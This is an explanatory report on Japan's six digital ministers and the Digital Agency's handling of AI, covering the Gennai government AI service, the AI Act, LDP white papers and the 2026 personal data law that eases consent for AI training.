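# Japan's digital ministers and Digital Agency leaders on artificial intelligence

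## The digital minister's office and the people who have led it

Japan's digital minister, officially the Minister for Digital Transformation, is the cabinet member in charge of the Digital Agency, which runs the state's shared digital systems and promotes digital reform. The agency opened on 1 September 2021, under Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga, with about 600 staff, around 130 of them from private companies. All six people who have held the ministerial post belong to the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the conservative party that has led Japan's government for most of the time since 1955.

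Artificial intelligence played a small part in the agency's early work. That changed after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT and brought generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, to a mass public. Chatbots like ChatGPT run on large language models, which are AI models trained on very large amounts of text. Two of the six ministers had left office before ChatGPT's release. The other four have had to take positions on whether officials should use generative AI, how far the law should restrict it, and how far Japan can depend on foreign systems. Until September 2026, another cabinet member was in charge of national AI strategy.

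### What the agency does and what its minister can decide

Most of the agency's money goes into computer systems. The Digital Agency's *令和８年度 予算及び機構定員（案）の概要* (2026), an outline of the draft budget for the fiscal year beginning in April 2026, put the total at 519.8 billion yen, 44.6 billion more than the year before. About 20.8 billion yen was for policy work, salaries and running costs. The rest was for information systems, including Mynaportal, the website where residents deal with the government online, and the cloud and office network that ministries share. The agency also steers local governments towards common standards for their core systems. Generative AI appeared twice in the outline, as a policy to promote and as a system to fund.

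The prime minister is the formal head of the Digital Agency, and the digital minister ranks one step below on the agency's May 2026 organisation chart (Digital Agency, 2026). Under the 2021 law that established the agency, the minister assists the prime minister, directs the agency's work and may issue formal recommendations to other ministries. Those ministries must give the recommendations due respect but are not obliged to follow them.

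A digital minister has fairly wide discretion inside the agency. The minister can choose which tools its engineers build, let its own staff try them first, and set priorities for money that the Diet, Japan's two-chamber parliament, has already approved. The minister needs the cooperation of others on matters outside the agency. The health minister is responsible for AI in hospitals, and the transport minister and the police are responsible for driverless cars. The cabinet decides on plans for the whole government, and it adopted the current priority plan for a digital society in June 2025. The Diet must vote on new laws and the annual budget.

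By long custom, LDP governments send their bills through the party's own policy committees before the cabinet approves them. A former minister who leads one of those committees can have more say over an AI bill than the serving digital minister, so the party careers of these six people matter as much as their months in office. In the Diet, ministers give answers that officials have drafted, which are good evidence of the government's agreed line but weaker evidence of what the minister personally thinks. Ministers have more room to express their own views at press conferences, and still more in party documents.

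### The six ministers

| Minister | In office | Prime minister | Other main portfolios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takuya Hirai | 1 September to 4 October 2021 | Yoshihide Suga | Digital reform, until the agency opened |
| Karen Makishima | 4 October 2021 to 10 August 2022 | Fumio Kishida | Administrative reform, regulatory reform |
| Taro Kono | 10 August 2022 to 1 October 2024 | Fumio Kishida | At different times: consumer affairs, the civil service, regulatory reform, digital administrative and fiscal reform |
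| Masaaki Taira | 1 October 2024 to 21 October 2025 | Shigeru Ishiba | Administrative reform, regulatory reform, cybersecurity |
| Hisashi Matsumoto | 21 October 2025 to 17 September 2026 | Sanae Takaichi | Digital administrative and fiscal reform, cybersecurity |
| Toshiharu Furukawa | Since 17 September 2026 | Sanae Takaichi | AI and digital reform, AI strategy, science and technology, cybersecurity, space, oceans, intellectual property, content |

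Hirai worked in advertising and ran a regional broadcaster before he entered politics. His longest period of responsibility for AI came before the agency existed, when he was minister for science and IT policy in 2018 and 2019. During that time the government adopted its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, a non-binding text on matters such as privacy, security and fairness. He was digital minister for 33 days, which he spent mostly on getting the new organisation running, and there is little record of what he said about AI in those weeks. He had more influence on AI afterwards, as a party politician. In 2023 he chaired the LDP's headquarters for digital policy while a project team under it, led by Taira, wrote the party's first white paper on AI. His chairmanship links him to the party's favourable view of generative AI, although a committee text does not prove his own opinion on any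 single point.

Makishima, a political scientist by training, also left office before ChatGPT appeared, but her main work as minister bears directly on AI. In November 2021 the Kishida government set up a commission to find what it called analogue regulations, which require an inspector to check something by eye, a qualified person to be on site, a notice to hang on a wall, or a citizen to turn up in person. A June 2022 plan covered about 5,000 such provisions, many of them from a time when nobody could imagine an alternative. If a regulation says that a person must inspect a structure by eye, an operator cannot lawfully use a drone and image-recognition software instead, however well they perform. Removing the requirement makes it legal to use AI but does not oblige anyone to do so. The Diet passed a package of the necessary amendments in June 2023, when Kono was minister. Makishima's public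 record on generative AI since leaving office is thin, and her work on paper and inspections is not a safe guide to her views on chatbots.

Kono, who followed her, had already been foreign minister and defence minister and had run Japan's Covid-19 vaccination campaign. He held the digital post for 783 days, longer than anyone else, and ChatGPT was released less than four months into his term. Taira had run a family wholesale business before entering the Diet. He is the only digital minister who took office with a record of AI policy work, as his project team had been writing the LDP's proposals on AI for more than a year.

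Hisashi Matsumoto is an emergency physician who first won a seat in the Diet in 2021. His surname causes some confusion because other recent ministers share it. The attendance list in the Cabinet Secretariat's *デジタル行財政改革会議（第14回） 議事録等* (2026), the record of a ministerial meeting on 7 July 2026, includes both Hisashi Matsumoto, who co-chaired as minister for digital administrative and fiscal reform, and Yohei Matsumoto, the education minister. A third, Takeaki Matsumoto, twice ran the communications ministry between 2022 and 2024.

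Furukawa is also a doctor and a lawyer. According to TMI Associates' *古川 俊治 弁護士 デジタル大臣就任のお知らせ* (2026), an announcement by the law firm from which he is now on leave, he trained as a surgeon at Keio University, earned a doctorate for work on testing how tumours respond to cancer drugs, and led clinical research on surgical robots after what the firm describes as their first clinical introduction in Asia. He qualified as a lawyer in 1999, later taught at Keio's law school and has sat in the upper house since 2007. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *古川俊治デジタル相はどんな人か* (2026), a news site's profile drawn from parliamentary records, counted 2,149 remarks by him in the Diet up to 17 November 2026, including 608 in the finance committee and 410 in the health committee. He twice chaired the upper house's special committee on regional revitalisation and the digital society, but a chair mostly manages proceedings,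 so those sessions offer little evidence of his views. Only 36 of the 2,149 remarks date from his time as minister, his first cabinet post.

### The officials around the minister

The agency's most senior non-political post is Chief Digital Officer, who advises the minister. Yoko Ishikura, an emeritus professor at Hitotsubashi University, was the first and stepped down in the spring of 2022 for health reasons. Takashi Asanuma replaced her on 26 April 2022, and Makishima presented him at a press conference (Digital Agency, 2022). Asanuma no longer has the job, although some reference pages still list him. The Cabinet Secretariat's *国・地方デジタル共通基盤推進連絡協議会 構成員* (2026), a membership list for a council of national and local officials, names Ikuo Misumi as Chief Digital Officer as of 20 August 2026. Furukawa arrived about a month later, so the top political and non-political posts both changed hands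 during the agency's sixth budget year.

Two other politicians serve under the minister, a state minister who acts as deputy and a parliamentary vice-minister, and both usually change with the cabinet. In Matsumoto's time they were Soichiro Imaeda and Hideto Kawasaki. The Digital Agency's *第11回デジタル社会構想会議 議事録* (2025) records that both attended the December 2025 advisory meeting with him to prepare the next priority plan. ITmedia AI＋'s *デジ庁のAI「源内」がまさかの擬人化* (2026) reported that a year later Ken Akamatsu, a parliamentary vice-minister and the author of the manga *Negima!*, drew a comic for the agency in which Gennai, its generative AI service for government employees, is a human character. Some readers liked the comic, and others thought the agency had better things to do.

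A team whose name translates roughly as "AI implementation coordination" handles day-to-day work on AI. In the May 2026 organisation chart, it sits in the Digital Agency's Strategy and Organisation Group, which also covers general coordination, personnel, relations with the Diet, data strategy and international strategy. The engineers, product managers, security experts and other specialists whom the agency recruits from the private sector have separate units. This placement suggests that the agency treats AI mainly as something to spread across government, which depends as much on persuading other ministries as on writing software.

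### Who was responsible for AI policy

For its first five years, the Digital Agency used and promoted AI inside government but was not in charge of national AI policy. A minister in the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister on matters involving several ministries, handled that policy along with science and technology. Digital ministers who talked about regulating AI in those years were therefore discussing a colleague's responsibility. Takaichi, now prime minister, held the science and technology post from 2022 to 2024. In her first cabinet, she gave the AI strategy portfolio to Kimi Onoda, who was also responsible for economic security.

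Two meetings in July 2026, shortly before the split ended, show how it worked. The staff for AI reform were due to move under the digital minister, while Onoda kept responsibility for AI strategy. On 7 July, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara, the government's main coordinator and spokesman, told ministers that the council on digital administrative and fiscal reform would become a council on AI and digital reform. It was to take charge of "AI transformation" (AX), the government's term for redesigning administration, industry and daily life around AI. The prime minister's office's *デジタル行財政改革会議* (2026) records that he promised to move the council's secretariat into the Digital Agency so that the agency could act as the command post for AX across society. The office's *人工知能戦略本部* (2026) reports that three days later, at a meeting of the AI Strategy Headquarters, Takaichi asked Onoda to take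 on the central AI tasks of leading work on strategies for particular sectors and arranging for Japan to host an international AI summit soon.

Takaichi closed most of that gap in the reshuffle of 17 September. In *高市内閣総理大臣記者会見* (2026), the prime minister's office's transcript of her press conference that evening, she said that digital reform of government and semi-public services could not be discussed without AI, so Furukawa would be minister for both AI and digital reform and AI strategy. She also gave Furukawa science and technology, space, oceans, cybersecurity, intellectual property and a new post for content strategy, to open up new areas for her growth strategy. Onoda stayed in the cabinet to concentrate on economic security and policy towards foreign residents.

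The merger avoids disputes between two ministers by having the person who buys and runs AI for the state also lead on the strategy and the law. But Furukawa has nine subjects to cover, several of them large enough to occupy a minister full-time. The merger is also incomplete. In the same reshuffle, Takaichi gave the economy minister, Ryosei Akazawa, a new post for putting AX into practice, with a focus on medicine, care, transport, construction and small firms. Regulatory reform, which Makishima and Taira had held together with the digital post, went to Hiroshi Nakatsuka of the Japan Innovation Party, the LDP's coalition partner.

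The new council, which Kihara and Furukawa chair jointly, reflects this sharing of duties. The cabinet created it on 20 October 2026 and abolished its predecessor, which dated from 2023. Akinai (2026), in *政府、AI・デジタル改革推進会議を設置*, counted thirteen ministerial seats on the council but only eight people to fill them, because many ministers hold several posts.

At the first meeting, on 22 October, Kihara asked Furukawa for two documents by the end of the year, according to the prime minister's office's *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (2026). One is a concrete picture of administration, industry and daily life in 2030 once AX has taken hold, and the other is a set of principles for the structural reforms AX requires. Kihara told him to press on with a review of the AI Act, Japan's 2025 law on promoting AI research, development and use, and to strengthen AISI, the AI Safety Institute, which works on evaluating AI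 safety. Furukawa is to work with Nakatsuka on revising regulations so that people and AI can share tasks, and with Akazawa on plans for AI-controlled robots and other machines. Kihara also called for a fresh check on the review of analogue regulations, which Makishima began five years earlier. Adoption and reform come first, in an interim report due by the end of December, and the remaining questions on AI governance are left until after New Year.

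At his first press conference, Furukawa began his description of the job with medicine, speaking of turning "medical DX into medical AX". DX is the older official shorthand for digital transformation. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that he had learned the extent of his duties only just before the announcement.

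## Whether government should be an early user of AI

Every digital minister since ChatGPT's release has supported using generative AI in government. They have differed mainly in how quickly they moved. The agency ran trials under Kono, and a working tool for about 1,200 people followed under Taira. Matsumoto extended it to a pilot for 180,000. A prototype that drafts ministers' answers to parliament appeared under Furukawa.

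### Three premises

The Digital Agency set out the shared argument in March 2026 in *Launch of Large-Scale Pilot Project of Government AI "GENNAI" targeting 180,000 Employees*. It argued that public services cannot do without AI because Japan is short of workers, that officials who use AI come to understand it and get better at their jobs, and that companies will invest in AI if the state goes first. Government documents often sum this up with a Chinese saying, "start with Kai". Kai was an adviser who told his king to attract talented men by first rewarding Kai himself.

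Japan's population is clearly shrinking and ageing, but it is less clear that government should use AI to cope with having fewer workers. The Digital Agency's best evidence that it should comes from jobs the agency's staff did for other ministries. Agency slides from February 2026 describe an agriculture ministry survey in which 8,095 rice growers described their production plans. The agency used AI to test more than 20 of the ministry's hypotheses against the replies, and estimated that this took three days instead of two months of one person's work. For the police, it built a filter for social media posts that seemed to recruit people for crimes, which cut the number that officers had to read to about a third. It also sorted 38,000 public comments for the land ministry.

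All of these jobs involve going through large amounts of text, which language models do well. But the two-month figure is the agency's own estimate, and the slides don't include a figure for criminal posts that the filter missed. Ministries can also ease a staff shortage by cutting work. The government tells them to review their work and drop some tasks in its guidance on working conditions, which the agency's August 2026 slides reproduce.

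The claim that officials learn by using AI depends on which officials use it. In the first three months of the Gennai service, half of the agency's section chiefs never used it, while younger staff and recruits from the private sector used it heavily. Many of the people who approve projects and budgets were therefore learning nothing from it. The cabinet's AI plan of December 2025 called for ways to make senior officials take the lead. The agency has used only questionnaires about satisfaction and time to measure whether users come to understand AI better. In its August 2026 slides, it also warns that people who rely too heavily on AI can lose skills and the habit of critical thinking. It urges staff to have the courage not to give AI a task they could not do themselves, and to stay able to do important work when AI is unavailable.

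The third premise has the least evidence. In April 2026 the agency released part of Gennai's source code for free, including for commercial use, and it plans a second release around February 2027. Companies have responded to public money, with KDDI, NTT Data, Toppan and others winning contracts under a 4.4 billion yen programme for government AI. But these contracts are weak evidence that a retailer or a hospital will adopt AI because ministries did. OpenAI had also been selling a business version of ChatGPT since August 2023, nearly two years before Gennai existed, so companies did not need to wait for the government.

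### Kono's trials and Taira's tool

In the spring of 2023 Kono said that ChatGPT might help with officials' paperwork, but he also noted its factual errors. That May, ministries agreed that their staff could not enter confidential information into public chatbots offered under standard terms of service. The limit was sensible, but it kept officials from using these chatbots for much of their writing, because documents such as draft bills and ministers' answers are confidential until publication. Meanwhile, the Digital Agency ran its own trial in fiscal 2023 to find appropriate uses for generative AI in administration, according to its notice on the trial.

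Gennai removed much of the obstacle. The agency's engineers built it in-house and opened it to all agency staff on 7 May 2025, while Taira was minister. Employees could enter information up to the middle of the government's three confidentiality levels, which covers material that is neither public nor secret. Besides a general chatbot that ran on American models, Gennai had about 20 tools for administrative work by August, including ones for researching legislation, searching past Diet answers, answering questions about the travel expenses system and checking official prose.

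On 27 May 2025, 20 days after the tool was introduced, senior officials from across government adopted a guideline on how ministries buy and use generative AI. It required each ministry to appoint a Chief AI Officer to supervise its AI systems, and it required extra checks for high-risk projects. Ministries write their own rules for staff within that framework. A Chief AI Officer is supposed to both spread the use of AI and control it, and these two jobs can conflict. The Digital Agency has the same two jobs and describes them as inseparable.

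The agency's usage report of August 2025 covers Gennai's first three months. About 950 of 1,200 employees used it more than 65,000 times in total, or roughly 70 times each. The agency concluded that generative AI was indispensable to public administration.

The weekly figures are less impressive. Between 292 and 385 people used Gennai in any one week, at most about a third of the staff. Weekly uses peaked at 6,907 in late May and had fallen to 3,093 by the end of July. The agency gave staff transfers, busy periods, interface changes and more skilful use as possible reasons. Use also varied widely around the average of 70, with 184 people using the service at least 100 times and 178 fewer than five times. Most kept to simple functions. The chatbot was tried by 717 people, and the next most popular tool, for writing documents, by 378.

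Of the 110 employees who answered a questionnaire, 87 said that Gennai helped them work more efficiently. Several gave examples, such as saving ten minutes each time they turned rough notes into meeting minutes. Others complained that it presented false statements as facts, did not cite its sources properly, or ran on older models than the ones they used at home. Some could not tell which of its many functions to use. One person found that official Diet records could take more than a month to appear online, so the search tool lacked the latest answers.

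### Matsumoto's rollout

Soon after Matsumoto took over, the agency published a reassuring survey result. According to MLex's *Japan foresees widespread government GenAI use by 2027* (2026), about 90 percent of government bodies were using generative AI by September 2025, with no reported risk incidents. The technology had reached nearly every part of the state, but the 90 percent figure counts a ministry with a handful of users the same as one with thousands, and it does not indicate what they used it for. The absence of reported incidents depends on what staff notice, what they consider an incident and whether they tell anyone. Digital Agency employees had complained of false answers in the summer of 2025, and evidently nobody classed those as incidents. The survey also predates the large rollout, so it cannot establish that a system with a hundred times as many users is safe.

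In December 2025 Takaichi ordered the government to give more than 100,000 employees access to Gennai by May. In February the agency was planning for about 130,000, and by March it had raised the figure to 180,000, at 39 public bodies. Matsumoto presented the pilot as a response to labour shortages and as a way to change how offices work, according to an AI-written summary of the Digital Agency's record of his press conference, *松本大臣記者会見(令和8年3月6日)* (2026).

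The Digital Agency's *Launch of Large-Scale Pilot Project for "Government AI GENAI" Targeting 180,000 Employees* confirmed that about 100,000 people had access to GENAI from 29 May 2026. The agency's slides from that month list the organisations still waiting for access: the defence, education, health and economy ministries, the nuclear regulator, regional tax offices and part of the courts. On 12 June, the government revised its 2025 guideline.

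Matsumoto set out to use AI visibly himself. His main example was officials' workload for the Diet, and in April he told the upper house's budget committee that the government would use AI to help draft answers. "I want to be among the first to use it," he said, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Govt to Use AI to Help Draft Parliamentary Responses* (2026). In May he told a full session of the upper house that Gennai had drafted the answer he was reading.

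The South Korean news site Digital Today described the exchange, relaying a report from ITmedia. Mizuho Umemura of the opposition party Sanseito had asked how much AI had contributed to that day's answers, and warned against stale, formulaic language. Matsumoto replied that he could not easily quantify AI's share of the work. He said staff had drafted his own answer with Gennai and checked the facts, and he had then reviewed and approved it. He argued that AI would make answers less formulaic because staff could spend less time on drafting and more on the content.

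His account shows that the procedure existed and that he was willing to defend it in public. It gives little evidence of how well the procedure works, since he did not say how much of the draft survived or how long the checking took. The subject was also easy for his staff, who knew more about Gennai than anyone else in government. Determining whether officials spend the time they save on checking would require evidence from many ministries and many questions.

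### From a Diet question to a minister's answer

Tools for preparing Diet answers developed in stages, which the agency set out in its March 2026 slides. Officials could already search the National Diet Library's records by keyword, but these searches often return far too many results. Gennai added a search tool that accepts queries in ordinary sentences and, in March 2026, a set of tools for analysing questions and past answers. The last stage is an application that also drafts the answers. NTT Docomo Business began developing it in April, with 102 experienced officials from 16 ministries as evaluators. The agency released a prototype on 30 October, about six weeks after Furukawa took office. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *国会答弁の原案、AIが作成支援 デジタル庁が源内で試行開始* (2026) explains how it works.

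Suppose a member of the Diet notifies the Digital Agency that she will ask how many officials use Gennai. The application first identifies the points she wants the minister to address. "Use" could mean the 180,000 people in the pilot, those who already have access, or those who open the service in a typical week. If the software misinterprets the word, every later step may be based on that error. Officials normally speak to the member to clarify her question, and the application suggests what they should ask.

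Next, officials load past answers, prepared questions and answers, and other documents into a library, which the AI searches and sorts. Here the library might contain February's plan for 130,000 users, March's target of 180,000 and May's figure of 100,000 with access. All three were correct when the agency published them. If the search doesn't account for the dates, or the library lacks the latest document, the answer would be out of date.

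The AI then writes one or more drafts, following officials' settings for the speaker's post, the committee and the level of detail. It may hallucinate, stating something plausible that has no basis in fact, or make a subtler mistake, such as writing that 180,000 officials "use" Gennai when that is the number the pilot is meant to cover. The application suggests likely follow-up questions and compares the draft with its reference documents and with earlier answers. This comparison can reveal contradictions, but it will not reveal a mistake that the draft repeats from one of the minister's earlier answers.

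Officials export the text to Word, check it against the sources, agree the wording with other ministries and obtain approval within their own. The agency leaves all of this to people, and its instructions forbid staff to adopt the AI's draft unchanged. The minister then gives the answer and takes responsibility for it. Officials can return the finished text to the library as source material for later drafts, so an error that everyone missed can reappear and be treated as precedent.

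The human check is the main safeguard, and it tends to happen late at night. The Cabinet Secretariat's personnel bureau surveyed the days between 27 February and 7 April 2026 when the Diet's budget committees were sitting. On average, officials could start on the last of the day's answers at 6:28 p.m. and finished all of them at 1:27 a.m., a gap of almost seven hours that has changed little since 2022. The application can shorten the searching and drafting, but it does not affect when questions arrive or handle the negotiations between ministries and the approvals that also take up those hours. Tired officials who receive a fluent draft at midnight may also be less inclined to question it than one they had to write themselves.

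About 80 percent of the evaluators who answered a questionnaire wanted to use the application, although they had volunteered for the project and were probably keener than most. Officials are trying it out during the extraordinary Diet session that opened on 5 October, and the agency plans a full service for the ordinary session in January 2027. Furukawa seems to deserve little of the credit, because the project started under Matsumoto and Nihon Jiji Shimbun's report on the launch quotes the agency, not the minister.

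### Results and obstacles in late 2026

The newest figures on Gennai as a whole also date from October. AiSeek's *源内の回答者71.7％が満足、週平均約1.83時間の短縮効果を推計* (2026), an AI-written summary of an agency survey, reports that 71.7 percent of the 6,439 respondents from across government were satisfied, and that 54.4 percent felt they saved at least an hour a week on work they used Gennai for. The agency estimated an average saving of 1.83 hours a week per user, a little under 5 percent of a civil servant's standard working week. It generally took the midpoint when people gave a range, and subtracted the extra time reported by those whose work took longer with AI.

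If the estimate is right, this is a real but modest gain. The estimate rests on the impressions of respondents, who make up less than 4 percent of the 180,000 people in the pilot. The 31.2 percent who said they hardly or never used Gennai and the share who were satisfied add up to more than 100 percent, so either some people are satisfied with a service they rarely use or the agency calculated the two shares from different groups.

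The comments complicate the first premise of the agency's argument. Some respondents used the time they saved to think harder or do work they had never got round to, so the quality of their work improved but their hours stayed the same. One welcomed AI even though it made a task take longer. These benefits are good reasons to use AI, but they do not help an office manage with fewer people. Other respondents feared that colleagues who cannot use AI would pass their work on to those who can.

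Senior officials increasingly see how offices are organised as the main obstacle. In June 2026 the Digital Agency told ministries that AI depends on well-managed data and that using shared systems like Gennai requires redesigning the work. The agency's *各府省庁AX/DXの更なる効果発現に向けた依頼事項について* (2026) added that the redesign has to happen before a ministry orders a system, and that the section in charge of a project usually cannot manage it alone. According to Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants, the agency believed that chat tools alone had brought little fundamental improvement.

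The agency is responding by adding AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own. Akinai (2026) reports in *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始* that the agency began introducing a chat-based version on 20 October, with a more powerful personal workspace to follow around December. Employees describe in ordinary language how they do a task, including their criteria and exceptions, and save the description as a "skill" that an agent can run and colleagues can reuse. The agency hopes this will preserve knowledge that would otherwise be lost when the person who has it leaves.

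Agents make checking harder, however. According to the agency's September 2026 slides, they can link dozens or even hundreds of steps, and people are supposed to stay involved rather than simply accept the result. An official who can compare a two-page draft with its sources line by line can hardly do the same for a hundred steps. On the day it launched the agents, the agency published safety rules, listed as the GENAI Standards in its *Government AI GENAI*.

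Public opinion of the project is harder to gauge. After Akamatsu's manga about Gennai appeared on X and Instagram on 30 November, some readers suggested making the character an official mascot. ITmedia AI＋ reported that critics were thinking of a data leak in the Government Solution Service, the office network that ministries share, which the agency had announced ten days earlier. A few posts about a comic don't measure trust in government AI, but the complaint points to a weakness in the agency's argument, since a state that wants to set an example for companies also has to protect its data.

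The pilot runs until March 2027, after which ministries are to pay for Gennai from their own budgets. The agency plans a second survey for around January and will then assess the pilot as a whole. On the usual timetable, ministries submit their budget requests by the end of August and the cabinet approves the draft budget in late December, so the government will settle most of the funding before it has those results.

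## How far AI should be regulated

When Japanese ministers debate AI regulation, they may mean duties for AI developers, such as testing a model for dangers before release. They may also mean changing old rules that stop people from using AI, often by requiring a human to do the job. Or they may mean data protection law, which determines what personal information developers can use to train models. The same politician can want tighter rules in one area and looser rules in another.

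Makishima worked on the review of old analogue regulations. Kono carried that review into law and took part in international talks on developers' duties. Taira also dealt with developers' duties, but mostly as a party politician. Matsumoto contributed mainly to data protection law. Furukawa is responsible for developers' duties and the reform of old rules. Hirai left office too soon to do much about any of these issues.

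### Kono and the G7 meeting in Takasaki

Japan chaired the G7 in 2023. Kono hosted the group's digital ministers in Takasaki on 29 and 30 April with Takeaki Matsumoto, the communications minister, and Yasutoshi Nishimura, the economy minister. The ministers agreed that AI rules should be risk-based, meaning stricter where AI can do more harm, and should leave room for innovation. They also accepted that G7 members might use different policy instruments to make AI trustworthy.

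That wording suited Japan, which relied on guidelines while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. It is the clearest position on developers' duties that Kono endorsed as minister. But all the G7 governments and the EU negotiated the text, so he may have accepted wording he would not have chosen himself.

In May 2023 the G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which by October had produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The communications ministry, not the Digital Agency, runs the process for Japan, and digital ministers have had a smaller part in these talks since the Takasaki meeting.

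### Taira, the party's white papers and the AI Act

Taira's project team wanted Japan to be the most AI-friendly country in the world, but it was also open to binding rules. Its first white paper, in April 2023, suggested that the government consider legal limits where AI threatened human rights, national security or democratic processes. In February 2024 volunteers from the team's working group outlined a "basic law for promoting responsible AI". Under this law, the government would designate the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Those companies would have to test their models for dangers, share information about risks and report regularly to the government, which could penalise them for breaking the rules. The companies would work out the technical details themselves.

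The AI Act that the Diet passed on 28 May 2025 contains none of these duties. Taira was digital minister by then, but Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for science and technology, steered the bill. Kiuchi also opened the discussion when the government's AI advisers met five days after it passed. Taira's deputy, Yasushi Hosaka, is the digital representative listed in the Cabinet Office's summary of that meeting, *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025).

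Most of the Act's duties fall on the government. The cabinet must adopt a basic plan for AI, and all ministers sit on an AI Strategy Headquarters under the prime minister. Article 13 requires the government to draw up guidelines in line with international norms. Article 16 lets it investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and interests, and then give companies guidance, advice and information. Companies must cooperate with the government's measures, but the Act sets no penalty for refusing.

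The Act is light because it bans no uses of AI, requires no approval before a model's release and imposes no fines. The EU's law allows fines of up to 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover for a prohibited use. Japanese developers still have to obey copyright, criminal and data protection law.

The Act faced an early test in October 2025, a month after it took full effect, when users of OpenAI's new video generator, Sora 2, were making clips that resembled famous anime characters. Taira said he hoped the company would change the service voluntarily and raised the possibility of measures under the AI Act if it did not. Those measures are limited to guidance and advice, so he had little to threaten the company with. Even so, the LDP's latest AI white paper, *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), reported that requests from the government and the party had led to some improvements by foreign companies.

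Taira also spoke that month about AI's effect on jobs and about young people who confide in chatbots. The AI Act has no specific rules on either subject. But the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画（案）* (2026), the July 2026 draft of the second basic plan, proposes continuing research into AI's effects on employment and, "as necessary", measures to protect young people.

The LDP published its new white paper on 19 May 2026, seven months after Taira left the cabinet. Taira has posted it on his website, and Takashi Asanuma, the former Chief Digital Officer, was in the working group behind it. The party argued that politicians should stop debating whether rules should be strict or loose and turn to the "design of trust", by which it meant combining legal rules, technical controls such as model testing and audits, and better knowledge of AI among its users.

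The LDP's detailed proposals would make the law stricter, although the phrase could easily be used to argue against new laws. The party asked the Cabinet Office to consider penalties for malicious companies that ignore requests under Article 16. It worried that in an emergency the Japanese government would have less information than the governments of the United States, China or European countries, which have wider powers to demand it. The party also revived part of the 2024 outline, asking the government to keep considering whether developers of AI that society depends on should report on their safety arrangements.

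Japanese governments usually wait for clear evidence of a problem before they draft a law. The white paper rejected this approach for AI because the evidence might be a serious accident. The party's examples included Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that had, the month before, found large numbers of unknown software flaws. Two days after the paper came out, party representatives gave Matsumoto a broader set of digital proposals. According to the Digital Agency's *Received a Proposal on “Digital Nippon 2026” from the Liberal Democratic Party* (2026), these centred on "responsible agile governance", the party's term for continually updating rules as the technology changes.

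### Matsumoto and the personal data bill

Japanese companies generally need people's consent to collect sensitive information about them, such as their medical history, criminal record, race or beliefs, or to pass their personal data to others. On 7 April 2026 the cabinet sent the Diet a bill to waive consent for producing statistics and for AI development that the law can treat as statistical work. Matsumoto had to defend the bill as the minister responsible for the privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission.

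Suppose a hospital wants to give scans and patient records to a company that is training software to detect cancer. They agree in writing that the company will use the data only for this, and they publish their names and a description of the project. The company may not pass the data on, and the result must not relate to identifiable people. The company could therefore train a model that recognises tumours in general, but it could not use the records to score individual patients or send them advertisements, even if it called this AI training. Under similar conditions, developers may also collect sensitive information that is already public, such as on websites.

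Matsumoto made his best-known argument for the bill at a press conference on 5 June. He said that Japan must not fall behind when AI is developing so fast, and that if it did not press ahead, "we'll end up becoming an 'AI colony'" (AsiaOne, *Japan could end up an 'AI colony' if it falls behind*, 2026).

The argument assumes that consent rules are a large part of what holds Japan back, and that relaxing them would help Japanese developers more than foreign ones. Matsumoto did not show that either assumption is true in the remarks AsiaOne quoted. Foreign companies can use the exemption too, if they can comply with Japanese law. According to *令和8年改正法案 国会審議状況* (2026), lawyer Masayuki Watanabe's account of the Diet debate, some opposition members used Matsumoto's own metaphor against his bill, fearing that this would turn Japan into a "digital colony". The government replied that the exemption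 did not relax the limits on sending data abroad.

Opposition parties also worried about leaks. The Centrist Reform Alliance repeatedly demanded that hospitals remove names and addresses before handing over records. Matsumoto, a former emergency doctor, answered that this was easy with data in neat tables, but that much of the data was not in that form and requiring it in every case would be too heavy a burden. He said that developers using scans that track pancreatic cancer, for example, do not need the patient's name, and that the government would ask for clearly unnecessary details to be deleted first.

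The government added that a hospital would break the law if it carelessly passed on names that were plainly unnecessary and easy to remove. This does limit what hospitals can share, but the limit depends on the hospital's judgement of what a developer needs. It also gives the least protection to records whose identifying details are hard to remove, such as doctors' free-text notes, which may contain many of them.

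An expert witness pointed out that training a model does not make the data anonymous. Attackers can sometimes extract training data from a finished model, or work out whether the data included a particular person's record. The government called the risk extremely low because the exemption requires developers to process the data until it no longer concerns individuals, but engineers may not always be able to guarantee this.

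The new penalties do little about leaks because they do not cover poor security. Companies that illegally obtain or use personal data will have to pay an amount equal to their unlawful profits, but only in serious cases that affect more than 1,000 people, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (2026). Communist members objected that poor security causes most serious leaks. The government answered that security failures range from deliberate to careless, and that it would be hard to calculate how much a company had saved through them. Watanabe records that the government described the penalties as a "small start" and agreed to look at them again in the law's three-yearly review.

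Doctors may limit how much data developers get. FACTA's *「個情法」改悪* (2026), a critical magazine article, reported that the Japan Medical Association had called the change "extremely dangerous". A health ministry politician also told the Diet that the exemption would not automatically release doctors from their duty of confidentiality. A hospital that meets all the conditions therefore still has to consider whether sharing the data is justified. Critics also found it odd that the new exemption requires no certification, when an older law lets only certified companies handle medical data. The government replied that certification would discourage the data use the bill was meant to encourage.

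Sakamaki (2026), in *Japan AI data debate puts privacy in political spotlight*, called the debate "unusually heated". The bill nevertheless became law on 10 July. The LDP and its coalition partner voted for it, as did two opposition parties, the Democratic Party for the People and Team Mirai. The Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito, Sanseito and the Communists voted against. Some penalty provisions take effect on 17 January 2027, according to Watanabe (2026), in *令和8年改正個人情報保護法の公布*, and most of the rest will follow within two years of promulgation in July 2026.

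The law combines deregulation with tougher enforcement. Katsuya Uga, a specialist in administrative and information law, thought the bill struck a balance and particularly welcomed the tougher enforcement. In an interview before the final vote, BUSINESS LAWYERS' *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), he said that the regulator had issued only one emergency order in 20 years because the conditions were so strict. The amendment relaxes those conditions. PwC's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) explains that the law also applies to companies abroad that handle data about people in Japan in order to sell them goods or services. However, the government admitted that collecting penalties from companies with no assets in Japan would be difficult.

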